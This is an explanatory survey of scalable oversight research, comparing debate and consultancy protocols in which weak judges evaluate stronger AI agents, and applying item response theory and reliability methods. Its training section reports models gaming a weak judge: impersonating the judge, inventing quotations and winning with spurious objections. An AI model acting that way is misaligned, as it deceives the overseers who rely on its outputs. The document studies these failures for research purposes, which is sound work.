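# Measuring whether scalable oversight protocols help weak judges: item response theory and reliability methods

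## What is being compared when two oversight protocols are tested?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system that may be better than its supervisor at the task. Developers train current models largely on people's judgements of their outputs, which becomes unreliable once people can no longer tell a good output from a bad one that looks good. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) call for supervision (labels, critiques or training rewards) that keeps working after models reach human level.

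A scalable oversight protocol is a fixed procedure in which a weaker judge, who may be a person or a smaller model, evaluates the answers of a stronger AI (the agent) with some help from AI. To find out whether a protocol helps, researchers have judges use it on a set of questions, count the correct verdicts, and compare the count with that from another protocol. The count depends not only on the protocol but also on how hard the questions were, how able the judges were, and how many of each the experimenters sampled. Educational testing has long had tools for separating these influences, chiefly item response theory and the study of reliability.

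### Why a judge needs help

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by what a person can do. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image. A person cannot perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. On harder tasks, answers may have flaws too subtle for the person to notice. A second AI could point out a flaw, but its objection might also be flawed, so the first AI needs a chance to reply. The exchange continues until it reaches a statement the person can check.

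Irving and his co-authors compare debate to the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a champion program's move is any good, but can let a second copy of the program play against the first and count the score at the end. Debate is meant to do the same for questions in ordinary language. It rests on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie, and they call this claim central but leave it to be tested by experiment.

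### One question under each protocol

Suppose the judge is a small language model that is bad at percentages, and it has to answer a question about a shop that raises a price by 20% and then cuts the new price by 20%. Is the final price the same as the original, or 4% lower? It is 4% lower, because 100 becomes 120, and 20% off 120 leaves 96.

Under **direct answering**, the judge sees the question and picks an answer with no help from any agent. This judge picks "the same" because the two percentages seem to cancel. Direct answering involves no oversight and is the baseline that a useful protocol ought to beat.

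Under **debate** two agents argue for opposite answers. In the version that Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran at Google DeepMind, the experimenters assign the sides, the debaters speak for three rounds by default, and the judge then reads the transcript and chooses. One debater says that equal and opposite changes cancel. The other says to start from 100 and work it through. The judge could not have set up the calculation alone but can follow it once it is on the page. (In the original 2018 game the agents state their own answers, which may even agree. Assigning the sides is a convenience of the experiments.)

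In **consultancy**, a single agent argues for one answer with no opponent, and the judge may question it. In assigned consultancy, the experimenters choose which answer the agent defends, and half the time they choose the wrong one. Kenton and colleagues run every question both ways, so their judge would see the price question once with a consultant who works through 100, 120 and 96, and once with a consultant who argues that the changes cancel. The format comes from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). In a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes consultancy as a stand-in for ordinary training on human feedback, where one model makes its case and a person rates it.

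Assigned consultancy is a pessimistic baseline. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) points out that if debate beats it, this shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is wrong half the time. That result is worth knowing, but it is a weak test of debate.

Open consultancy lets the agent choose which side to argue. Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argues that this works even with an agent that would like to deceive, provided that training rewards it for being convincing. If the best case for the truth convinces the judge more than the best case for the falsehood, such an agent will argue for the truth. A commenter on the post objected to this condition, because a judge who lacks expertise and hears only one side has no particular reason to find the truth more convincing. For example, one can write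 a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and the false one becomes less convincing only when the judge sees both. Settling the disagreement requires measuring how convincing arguments are to a given judge under a given protocol.

On the price question, a strong agent would know the answer and argue for "4% lower", so a judge who always agreed with the agent would be right here but wrong whenever the agent was. In the open consultancies of Kenton and colleagues, the agent chose the correct answer on 88% of questions with a source text, 84% of questions without one, and 71% of questions with images, so the agent's choice determined a good part of the judge's accuracy before the judge read anything. Open consultancy is also the protocol closest to everyday use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares consultancy to deciding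 whether to accept one model's answer.

**Proposer-critic debate** adds an opponent back without forcing anyone to defend a side. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one agent proposes an answer and argues for it, and a second agent agrees or disagrees. The critic should agree if the proposer says "4% lower", but disagree and give the worked example if the proposer says "the same". The judge then decides whether the proposed answer is correct.

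This last detail means the judge grades one answer instead of choosing between two, so direct answering is no longer a like-for-like baseline. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles, one of Elasky and colleagues' judge models (Gemini 3 Flash) solved 12.5% of the puzzles alone, whereas random guessing would grade a proposed solution correctly half the time, so the two percentages can't be compared directly. They therefore use direct answering only to gauge how hard the tasks are, and compare debate with open consultancy, including a version in which the judge sees the proposed answer but no arguments.

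### Known answers and a deliberately weak judge

Scalable oversight is meant for questions where nobody can check the judge's verdict, but an experiment needs questions where someone can. Most experiments get around this with some version of "sandwiching", which Cotra (2021) proposed in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. The experimenters find a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The weaker group tries to get good work out of the model without help from the experts, who only mark the result at the end. In Cotra's running example, laypeople try to get good medical advice from a language model, and clinicians then judge whether they succeeded.

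Bowman and colleagues simplified this by dropping the experts and marking against the answer key of an existing test. Nearly all later work does the same. Applying the results to the real problem requires extrapolation. If a protocol lifts a non-expert to expert level, then perhaps it would also lift an expert to a level that nobody can yet check, but no experiment with an answer key can test whether it would.

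The judge also has to be weaker than the agent, and experimenters arrange this in different ways.

- *Less ability.* Kenton and colleagues, and Elasky and colleagues, use smaller or older models as judges. The size of the gap varies a great deal. In one of the pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested on programming problems, the judge solved 65% alone and the agent 74%; in one of their puzzle pairings the figures were 12.5% and 62.5%.
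- *Less information.* Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ask comprehension questions about short stories that the agents can read and the judge cannot. Michael and colleagues also hide the text, with skilled human debaters among those arguing. Bowman and colleagues let people see the story but gave them five minutes for a text that takes 15 to 30.
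- *Fewer tools.* Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues gave a calculator to the agent and none to the judge, on school mathematics problems.

Whether the judge can see the text affects what a difference between protocols means. When the text is hidden, a debater who quotes from it gives the judge evidence that direct answering does not, so part of any gain comes from access to the story. Elasky and colleagues interpret the earlier results this way, so they let their own judges see the whole problem. A judge who can see everything and still cannot solve the problem gains only if the arguments make the answer easier to check. Accuracy would rise in both experiments, but averaging the two rises would be a mistake because they measure different things.

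Keeping the judges weak can also mean excluding people. Bowman and colleagues recruited five participants for each of their two tasks and, in each group, left one out of the results for being too good. Without assistance, the person excluded from the exam-question task scored 84%, while the others averaged 57%. On the timed reading task, the scores were 89% and 49%. These two people were not weaker than the model, so excluding them was right under the logic of sandwiching. But the reported benefit applies only to the judges who were kept, and Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that the exclusions make it harder to see cases where the model's assistance doesn't help.

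### The table behind the accuracy figure

The raw data from any protocol have one row for each verdict. Here is an invented fragment for the price question, with two judges and one agent model, M.

| Judge | Item | Protocol | Agent | Transcript | Verdict | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1 | Price | Direct answering | none | none | Same | 0 |
| J1 | Price | Debate | M against M | T1 | 4% lower | 1 |
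| J2 | Price | Debate | M against M | T1 | Same | 0 |
| J1 | Price | Consultancy, wrong side | M | T2 | Same | 0 |
| J1 | Price | Consultancy, right side | M | T3 | 4% lower | 1 |

An item is one question or task on which a judge gives a verdict. The transcript needs its own column because running the same protocol twice on the same item will produce different arguments, some better than others, and because several judges may read the same transcript.

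Published comparisons mostly average the last column within each protocol and report the result as judge accuracy, which discards every other column. Suppose judges in a consultancy are right 95% of the time when the consultant has the right side and 45% when it has the wrong side, while judges in a debate are right 70% of the time whichever debater speaks first. Both protocols score 70%, but the consultancy judges approve a wrong answer 55% of the time when they hear one defended, which is the error that oversight exists to prevent. The average also hides how many items were tested. A table of 1,000 rows might contain 1,000 items with one verdict each, or ten items with a hundred verdicts each. The two averages could be identical, but the second experiment would still provide very little evidence about how judges would do on an eleventh item.

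The item column is the easiest to overlook, and the study by Kenton and colleagues shows why it matters. For open consultancy, they reused the assigned consultancies in which the assigned side matched the answer the agent gave when asked directly, instead of generating new transcripts. The judges, prompts and arguments are therefore the same under both names. Even so, among the runs where the consultant argued for a wrong answer, judges did worse in open consultancy than in assigned consultancy. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the questions the agent itself gets wrong are harder than average. Unless the gap is due to chance, it must come from the selection of questions, because the open runs are a subset of the assigned ones. The selected questions could be harder for the judge, or the agent could argue better for a wrong answer it believes, and we can't tell which from accuracy alone.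 A reader who saw only the two averages would attribute the difference to the protocol.

In a milder case, Bowman and colleagues had participants answer one random sample of 100 questions with the model's help and a different random sample of 100 without it. Accuracy on the exam questions was 57% without help and 75% with it. Random samples of that size rarely differ enough in difficulty to produce an 18-point gap, so the conclusion that the model helped looks safe. A gap of three or four points, however, could have come from a difference in difficulty between the samples.

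### Ability, difficulty and the Rasch model

School exams have the same problem. If two pupils sit different papers and one scores 70% and the other 60%, we can't tell who knows more without knowing how hard each paper was. Item response theory is a family of statistical models built for this situation. The models place each respondent's ability and each item's difficulty on a common scale, and the gap between the two determines the probability of a correct response.

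The simplest member is the one-parameter logistic model, or Rasch model. Write θ (theta) for the judge's ability, b for the item's difficulty and p for the chance of a correct verdict. Then

log( p / (1 − p) ) = θ − b, or equivalently p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

The odds of being correct are p / (1 − p), so a chance of 0.75 gives odds of 3 to 1. The natural logarithm of the odds is called the log-odds, and its scale is the logit scale. When ability equals difficulty, the log-odds are zero and the judge has an even chance of being correct.

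Suppose one judge has ability 2 and another has ability 1. On an item of difficulty 1, the abler judge has log-odds of 1, which is a 73% chance of a correct verdict, and the weaker judge has log-odds of 0, or 50%. On an easier item, of difficulty 0, the chances are 88% and 73%. The abler judge's lead has shrunk from 23 to 15 percentage points, though neither judge has changed. But the abler judge's odds are e, or about 2.72, times the weaker judge's on both items, and would be on any other, because the difficulty cancels when one log-odds is subtracted from the other. The main reason to prefer the logit scale for comparisons is that, under the model, the distance between two judges does not depend on which items they judged. Only distances on this scale have meaning. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, so an ability of 2 is not "twice" an ability of 1.

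*Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems from Stanford AIMS Lab, explains that if the Rasch model holds and every judge answers the same items, the number of correct verdicts contains all the information in the data about a judge's ability. Under those conditions, average scores can be used to rank judges, but this does not justify using them to compare judges or protocols tested on different items.

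A common reason the Rasch model fails to hold is that items differ in discrimination, which is how sharply an item separates abler judges from weaker ones. The two-parameter model allows for this by multiplying the gap between ability θ and difficulty b by a discrimination a, so the log-odds of a correct answer become a(θ − b). The Rasch model is the special case in which every item has the same discrimination. A judge whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, whatever the item's discrimination. A judge one unit abler has an 88% chance if the discrimination is 2 but only a 62% chance if it is 0.5, so it would take many items of the second kind to tell the two judges apart.

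Two other assumptions of the Rasch model can fail when the respondent is a judge in an oversight experiment. The first is that the probability of a correct answer approaches zero for very hard items. A judge guessing between two answers is right half the time, and richer models add this guessing floor. The second is that verdicts are independent once ability and difficulty are fixed. This can fail when several questions are about one story, or when several judges read the same unusually persuasive transcript.

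Item response theory is well established, but it has to be adapted here because a debate judge, unlike an exam candidate, does not work alone. The natural adaptation is to add terms to the model that let the protocol raise or lower the judge's log-odds. A person who has seen a question cannot answer it fresh again, so examiners can never observe that person's p. An AI judge with no memory between runs, by contrast, can judge the same transcript a hundred times, and the share of correct verdicts estimates p directly, give or take about five percentage points.

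Reliability is a separate idea that applies to any kind of score, including plain averages. It is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from real differences rather than measurement error. For example, if judges' true accuracies have a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, their variance is 25. If each judge gives 100 verdicts, chance adds a variance of about 21, so the reliability is 25 / (25 + 21), or about 0.54, and nearly half of the variance in the judges' scores is noise. With 400 verdicts each, the reliability rises to about 0.83. Reliability depends on the group of judges as well as the test, because a group of equally able judges will give a reliability of zero however carefully they are measured.

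### An invented comparison

Suppose a laboratory tests protocols A and B with the same judge, on 200 items each. The judge has an ability of 1, and neither protocol makes any difference. The Rasch model gives the judge an 88% chance of answering an easy item (difficulty −1) correctly and a 50% chance on a hard one (difficulty 1). The items for A came from a recent, difficult test and those for B from an older one, so the mix of easy and hard items differs.

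| | Protocol A: correct / tested | Protocol B: correct / tested |
|---|---|---|
| Easy items | 44 / 50 (88%) | 132 / 150 (88%) |
| Hard items | 75 / 150 (50%) | 25 / 50 (50%) |
| All items | 119 / 200 (59.5%) | 157 / 200 (78.5%) |

Protocol B leads by 19 points overall, even though the two protocols are equally accurate on easy items and equally accurate on hard ones. The mix of items can even hide a real advantage for protocol A. If A adds 0.5 to the judge's log-odds of being correct on every item, accuracy under A rises to 92% on the easy items and 62% on the hard ones. Its overall accuracy rises to about 70%, but B still leads by almost nine points.

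## What have the experiments found so far?

In published tests, the effect of debate on judges' accuracy ranges from large gains to large losses. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, people judged 88% of questions correctly after an AI debate, against 60% with no help. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), a small AI judge's accuracy fell from 72% to 48% after it read the debates. The protocol's true effect in these studies is unknown, so any explanation of the spread has to start from their designs. The design difference that most clearly separates the results is whether the judge could see the material the question was about.

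### When the judge cannot see the text

The early experiments used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Its hard questions are those that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the text but people with unlimited time got right. Parrish and colleagues tested debate on these questions twice in 2022 with human debaters and judges, once with a single turn of argument and once with two. According to Kenton and colleagues, debate did not significantly improve judge accuracy in either experiment.

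*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* also used human debaters, but 12 of its 19 participants belonged to a university debate team, and judges could extend the argument for as many rounds as they wanted. Each extra round slightly lowered the judge's score, which gave them a reason to stop. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of assigned consultancies (p = 0.04, so if the two protocols were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 25). Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy only in June 2023, four months into data collection, after the judges had had some practice. If practice helped, the timing favoured consultancy and the true gap may be larger. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate's advantage disappeared, with judges right 78% of the time under debate and 80% under consultancy.

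Khan and colleagues then found a clear advantage for debate on the same kind of question, using AI debaters. Human judges were 88% accurate with debate and 78% with consultancy, in which a single AI advises the judge. AI judges were 76% accurate with debate, 54% with consultancy and 48% without any help, which is what guessing would give. Human judges in the earlier study did about as well with consultancy (80%) but worse with debate (78%).

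The quality of the arguments is a plausible reason. Michael and colleagues suspected that they had not tuned GPT-4's prompt enough to bring out its full ability. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used a model to pick the most persuasive. In Khan and colleagues' tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters raised accuracy under debate, and more persuasive consultants lowered it under consultancy. But they also ran a fixed three rounds and kept only 21 of their 30 recruits as judges, after testing how far the recruits agreed with one another and how well they explained their verdicts. Either choice could explain part of the ten points.

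### When the judge can see everything

Kenton and colleagues took 128 questions from each of nine tasks. Three tasks came with an article that only the debaters could read. Five others, including school mathematics, formal logic and graduate-level science, had no article, and the last combined text with images that the judge could also see. In the main experiments, Gemini Pro 1.5 supplied the arguments and four models each served as the judge. Debate beat assigned consultancy on every task, although the paper's main text and appendix differ on whether the gap is significant on the task with images.

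The comparison with direct answering is less favourable. On the tasks with a hidden article, debate helped every judge except the weakest, but judges did better still when they could simply read the article. On the five text tasks with nothing hidden, the result depended on the judge:

- Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse with debate than alone.
- GPT-3.5 did better with debate (p = 0.037).
- Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference (p = 0.1).
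- Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters, did worse with debate.

Kenton and colleagues regard the two middle judges as the most informative, because one of the others was too weak to follow the arguments and the other had no stronger model to learn from. That is reasonable, but it leaves only one positive result, whose p-value of 0.037 would not be significant after correcting for the four judges tested.

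They also read 24 debates in which the strongest judge had reached the wrong verdict. Twelve of these concerned formal logic, and in 11 of those the judge had made a logical error of its own. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the opponent's case, but the judge had failed to use it.

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues returned to such tasks with newer models and a stronger baseline. On 976 coding problems and 120 logic puzzles, they compared proposer-critic debate with open consultancy, which is the same protocol without the critic.

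Their outcome measure is macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for correct solutions and one for incorrect solutions. The F1 for correct solutions is the harmonic mean of the share of correct solutions that the judge accepted and the share of accepted solutions that were correct. The other F1 is the same calculation for incorrect solutions and rejections. The table gives the gain from debate in points on a 0–100 scale, with a 95% interval.

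| Agent and critic / judge | Task | Solved alone: agent, judge | Gain from debate | Judge did its own checking: consultancy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Coding | 74%, 65% | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100%, 100% |
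| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Coding | 68%, 59% | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Coding | 65%, 52% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67%, 53% |

Three pairings gained a lot and two gained little or nothing. The gap in problem-solving ability doesn't explain the split. Qwen3-4B trailed its agent by 13 points and gained nothing, while Qwen3.5-35B trailed its agent by less than nine and gained 14. Models were better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five pairings, so that doesn't explain the split either.

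Elasky and colleagues propose instead that debate helps when two conditions hold. First, the critic must classify solutions more accurately than the judge does when the judge sees only the solution. In the gpt-oss pairing the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and in the last Qwen pairing it was only 0.7 points better, so neither critic could add much. Second, the judge must check the critic's claims. The last column of the table shows how often the judge had worked through the problem itself, among reviewed transcripts in which its verdict was correct. In the two pairings that did not gain from debate, this share fell when a critic was added, and judges tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it.

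The explanation was drawn from the same data it fits. In each of the five pairings, the two conditions either both held or both failed, so the experiment can't show that each is necessary. Both puzzle pairings gained, so the only comparison between successes and failures comes from the coding problems, where one pairing gained and two did not. For these reasons, Elasky and colleagues call the explanation a hypothesis. They also warn that it does not carry over neatly to debates with assigned sides, so it can't simply explain the mixed results of Kenton and colleagues.

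The size of the gain also depends on details of the set-up. For the coding problems, the judge was instructed to distrust the agent's defence of its own solution. When Elasky and colleagues removed this and similar warnings for the first pairing, the gain fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points, because the judge scored 77 instead of 69 under consultancy and about the same under debate. The gain shrank in much the same way with a stronger judge.

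Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the three pairings that improved, judges who saw only that statement agreed with judges who saw the full debate on 94% to 99% of verdicts. Adding more argument from one side did not produce the same benefit. In the two Qwen pairings, a second, independent consultant made no significant difference in one case and lowered macro-F1 by 5.6 points in the other.

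In the pairings that gained, the judge's macro-F1 with a critic was within three points of the critic's own. A developer could therefore have obtained almost the same score without a judge by recording whether the critic agreed. That would be safe only if the critic had no reason to mislead. These critics had none, because nobody had trained them to win, so the experiment does not test the cases debate is meant for, where the critic might mislead.

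### When people give a verdict before they hear any arguments

In two studies, human judges answered both before and after the arguments, so each judge supplied their own baseline. The earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They judged whether claims from a set of 121 were true. GPT-4o wrote the arguments and could cite reference sources, and the judges could ask it questions. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 assigned consultancies.

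The consultancy average combines sessions where the consultant argued for the truth with sessions where the consultant argued for a falsehood. Based on the counts Rahman and colleagues give, judges ended up right in about 84% of the former and about 37% of the latter, so they mostly followed the consultant in both cases.

Rahman and colleagues report that debate helped people with mainstream views most. It beat consultancy by 15.2 points in that group and by 4.7 points among the sceptics, where its lead was not significant. These results alone do not establish that the effect differs between the groups, and their regression, which tested this directly, found no clear evidence that it does (p = 0.13). The regression accounts for some participants being better judges than others, since each took part in several sessions. It has no term for some claims being harder than others, although each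 claim came up in about seven sessions on average.

Carro and colleagues published the second study in October 2026. They wanted topics on which people have an opinion but little knowledge, and chose ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and images of black holes. For each development, they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. One pair gives two accounts of American policy in the 1970s, either that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights or that it paid for exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable.

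In a single session, each participant chose the statement they believed and rated their confidence. Some then read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and others questioned a single copy that argued for an assigned statement (consultancy). Afterwards they chose again. The 507 participants were spread over five conditions, several of which involved group discussion or a follow-up question on a related matter. The main comparison is between 92 people in debate and 80 in consultancy.

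| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.25%) |
| Right after | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.75%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |

Carro and colleagues use McNemar's test to check whether the people who changed their answer, who are the only ones the test counts, moved in one direction more often than chance would allow. In debate, 19 people moved towards the truth and four moved away from it, which is significant after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.028). In consultancy, 16 moved towards the truth and 18 moved away from it.

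These tests compare each group with its own starting point, not with the other group. Debate leads by about nine points on final scores, with a rough 95% interval of −6 to 24, so the lead could be due to chance. It leads by about 19 points on the change from the starting score, with an interval of roughly 2 to 36. The two leads differ because the debate group started ten points lower, which also gave it more errors to correct.

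The way people changed their answers suggests that the low start is not the whole explanation. Of the people who began with the wrong answer, 35% corrected it after a debate and 41% after a consultancy. Of those who began with the right answer, 11% abandoned it after a debate and 44% after a consultancy. Consultants therefore persuaded people to abandon right answers at about the same rate as wrong ones, while debate had the advantage that few people abandoned a right answer. Rahman and colleagues found a similar difference among judges with mainstream views, who switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 9% of debates and 23% of consultancies.

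Carro's two groups differed in format as well as in the number of speakers. People in the debate condition read a finished transcript, while those in consultancy held a live conversation. Confidence rose from 58 to 68 on a 100-point scale in debate and from 57 to 73 in consultancy, although accuracy did not improve in consultancy.

Debate also seemed to help on related questions, but the evidence is weak. When Carro and colleagues followed a debate with a question about a different aspect of the same topic, 58.4% of 89 people answered correctly, which is not significantly better than guessing. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy, which was 63% before and 62% after. Pooling the separate verdicts of three people by majority vote worked better. The accuracy of these groups rose from 43% before debate to 62.5% after, though Carro and colleagues assembled the groups afterwards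 from people who had seen the same debate.

### The same debates with AI judges

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to eight AI judges. Most of the commercial models were already highly accurate, so they had little room to improve. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% (p = 0.044). Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o started between 86% and 93% and showed no significant change. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79% after debate, just short of significance, and from 84% to 77% after consultancy. All three small open models did worse after debate, and the loss was significant for one of them, Gemma-3-4B, which fell from 72% to 48%.

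To give the judges something to learn, Carro and colleagues instructed the models to hold either a true or a false belief about the general topic. With these instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 50% to 60% after debate, and GPT-4o from 54% to 61%. Claude Sonnet 4's average barely changed, from 52% to 51%, but its score rose from 91% to 93% with a true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with a false one. Consultancy instead moved both of these scores towards the middle. It isn't clear how much of this counts as changing a judge's mind. The instructions were to answer from the assigned viewpoint and also to revise it if given good reasons, so a model that stayed wrong may have been following the first instruction.

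Results with AI judges were more favourable in the study by Rahman and colleagues, where debate beat consultancy for all five kinds of AI and human judge. Models that imitated the human participants, with the same demographic details and beliefs, scored highest, at 78.5%.

### When the verdict trains the agent

All the results so far come from agents that stayed the same throughout the experiment. In practice, developers would train the agent using the judge's verdicts as the reward, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when the judge is an AI. This training would reward the agent for arguments that fool the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested the effect of such training on competition-style mathematics problems. They trained a model to write solutions that a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash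 Lite, would accept. In the debate version, the same model also learned to write critiques, and received a higher reward for them when the judge rejected the solution.

Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or another participant. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the answer key. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on a weak judge and training on the answer key. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

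The critics trained by Kenton and colleagues behaved very differently from those of Elasky and colleagues. They often conceded early in training but rarely by the end, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. With no limit on length, the critic wrote more and more and won almost every time, so Kenton and colleagues capped critiques at 150 words or fewer. When they weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and shortening its replies, the critic invented quotations. In that setting, letting the solver answer the critic improved the judge's verdicts, whereas rebuttals had made no difference for Elasky and colleagues. Rebuttals may matter more when the critic has learned to bluff.

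A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in 2026 was less encouraging. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, which their model could mostly solve before training began. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened the model by limiting how long it could reason. The two experiments also used different models and training methods, so it isn't clear which of these differences mattered.

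### The studies side by side

| Study | Items | Judges | Debate compared with | Outcome | Statistical test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | Hard story questions, text hidden | People, from a pool of 19 | Assigned consultancy | Accuracy | Test of proportions |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Test sets of 400 and 153 hard story questions, text hidden | 21 people; AI models | Assigned consultancy; no help | Accuracy | Standard errors (AI judges) |
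| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Nine tasks of 128 questions, text hidden in three | Four AI models | Assigned consultancy; direct answering | Accuracy | Permutation test |
| Rahman and colleagues, 2025 | 121 claims | 68 people; AI models | Assigned consultancy; judge's first answer | Accuracy and confidence | Includes logistic regression with a term for each participant |
| Elasky and colleagues, 2026 | 976 coding problems, 120 puzzles | Five AI models | Open consultancy | Macro-F1 | Paired bootstrap over tasks |
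| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Competition-style mathematics problems | One AI model, also in a weakened form | Training without a critic | Solver's accuracy; judge's agreement with the answer key | Estimated probability of the higher peak, from pooled runs |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | 100 pairs of statements | 92 people in debate, 80 in consultancy; eight AI models | Judge's first answer | Accuracy | McNemar's test |

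Several of these differences could produce conflicting results even if debate worked equally well everywhere. The best evidence that hidden text matters comes from the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, because its main experiments changed the tasks while keeping the debaters and most of the judges the same. Debate had a clear advantage over direct answering on the tasks with a hidden article, but the advantage mostly disappeared on the others. A study that uses only story questions will therefore tend to show a larger benefit from debate than one that uses only mathematics.

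The choice of baseline can change which of two studies shows the larger benefit from debate. Compared with the judges' own first answers, scores rose 16 points after debate for Carro's participants and seven for Rahman's. Compared with final scores under consultancy, debate's advantage was nine points for Carro's participants and ten for Rahman's. The results for the small model Qwen2.5-7B differ more sharply. As a judge for Rahman and colleagues, it scored 19 points higher with debate than with consultancy, but for Carro and colleagues it did worse after debate than before. Both results could be true, since debate can lower a judge's accuracy by less than consultancy would.

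A judge's starting score limits how much it can gain. Gemini 3 Flash began at 93% on Carro's statements and could have gained at most seven points, while the people in the debate condition began at 41%. Gains on different outcome measures are also not directly comparable, so 14 points of macro-F1 is not equivalent to 14 points of accuracy.

The statistical tests also measure different things. Elasky and colleagues drew repeated samples from their tasks, so their intervals show how much the gain might change with new coding problems or puzzles for the same two models. They don't show whether a sixth pairing of models would gain anything. In Carro's study, each person judged a single pair of statements. Their answers before and after can show that they changed their mind, but when someone gets a pair wrong, we can't tell whether the pair was hard or the judge was weak.

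## Which number should stand for a protocol's success?

An item response model could separate the effect of question difficulty from that of judge ability, but researchers first have to decide what counts as success, because the model estimates a protocol's effect on whatever outcome they record for each verdict. Suppose they record whether the verdict was correct, and one protocol leads judges to approve everything a reliable agent proposes. The model will show a large improvement, even though the judges also approve the agent's mistakes. Testing more questions will make the estimate more precise but won't fix this problem.

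### The case for judge accuracy

Judge accuracy is the obvious outcome to record. It requires only an answer key, and it measures how often someone who acted on the judge's verdicts would be right. It also matters when developers use verdicts as training rewards, so Kenton and colleagues use it as a proxy for how good a training signal a protocol would provide.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object with an example they call OpenTrust, in which the agent chooses which answer to defend and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so this judge would be right more than 90% of the time without reading anything. Few weak judges could match that under any protocol. But if the developer swapped in an agent that always lied, the judge's accuracy would fall to zero.

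Kenton and colleagues found something similar when they compared open consultancy with "open debate", in which one debater defends the answer it would have chosen itself and the other must oppose it. In open consultancy, judges were about as convinced when the consultant had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. In open debate, they caught far more of the agent's wrong answers but also rejected somewhat more of its right ones. On the tasks with a hidden article, the agent chose correctly 88% of the time, and open consultancy had the higher accuracy because the extra rejections of right answers outweighed the extra wrong answers caught. Anyone choosing by accuracy on these tasks would have picked the protocol in which judges caught fewer mistakes.

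### What should debate have to beat?

When the consultant's side is assigned at random, a judge gains nothing by always agreeing and scores exactly 50%. Julian Michael gave this as the main reason for the design in a reply to *Open consultancy*. A judge could defer to an agent known to be 90% accurate and score 90% "while not supervising it at all", but could not do this in a debate between assigned sides. If consultancy and debate both start from 50%, their final accuracies are comparable, and any information the judge gets from the arguments is easier to detect. Michael did not intend anyone to answer real questions by consulting an agent that is wrong half the time.

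Assigned consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, and it may get easier as agents improve. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of how judges defer to AI advice, cites Khan and colleagues' finding that judges agree more often with stronger consultants and become less accurate as a result. Debate's lead over assigned consultancy could therefore grow even if accuracy under debate stayed the same.

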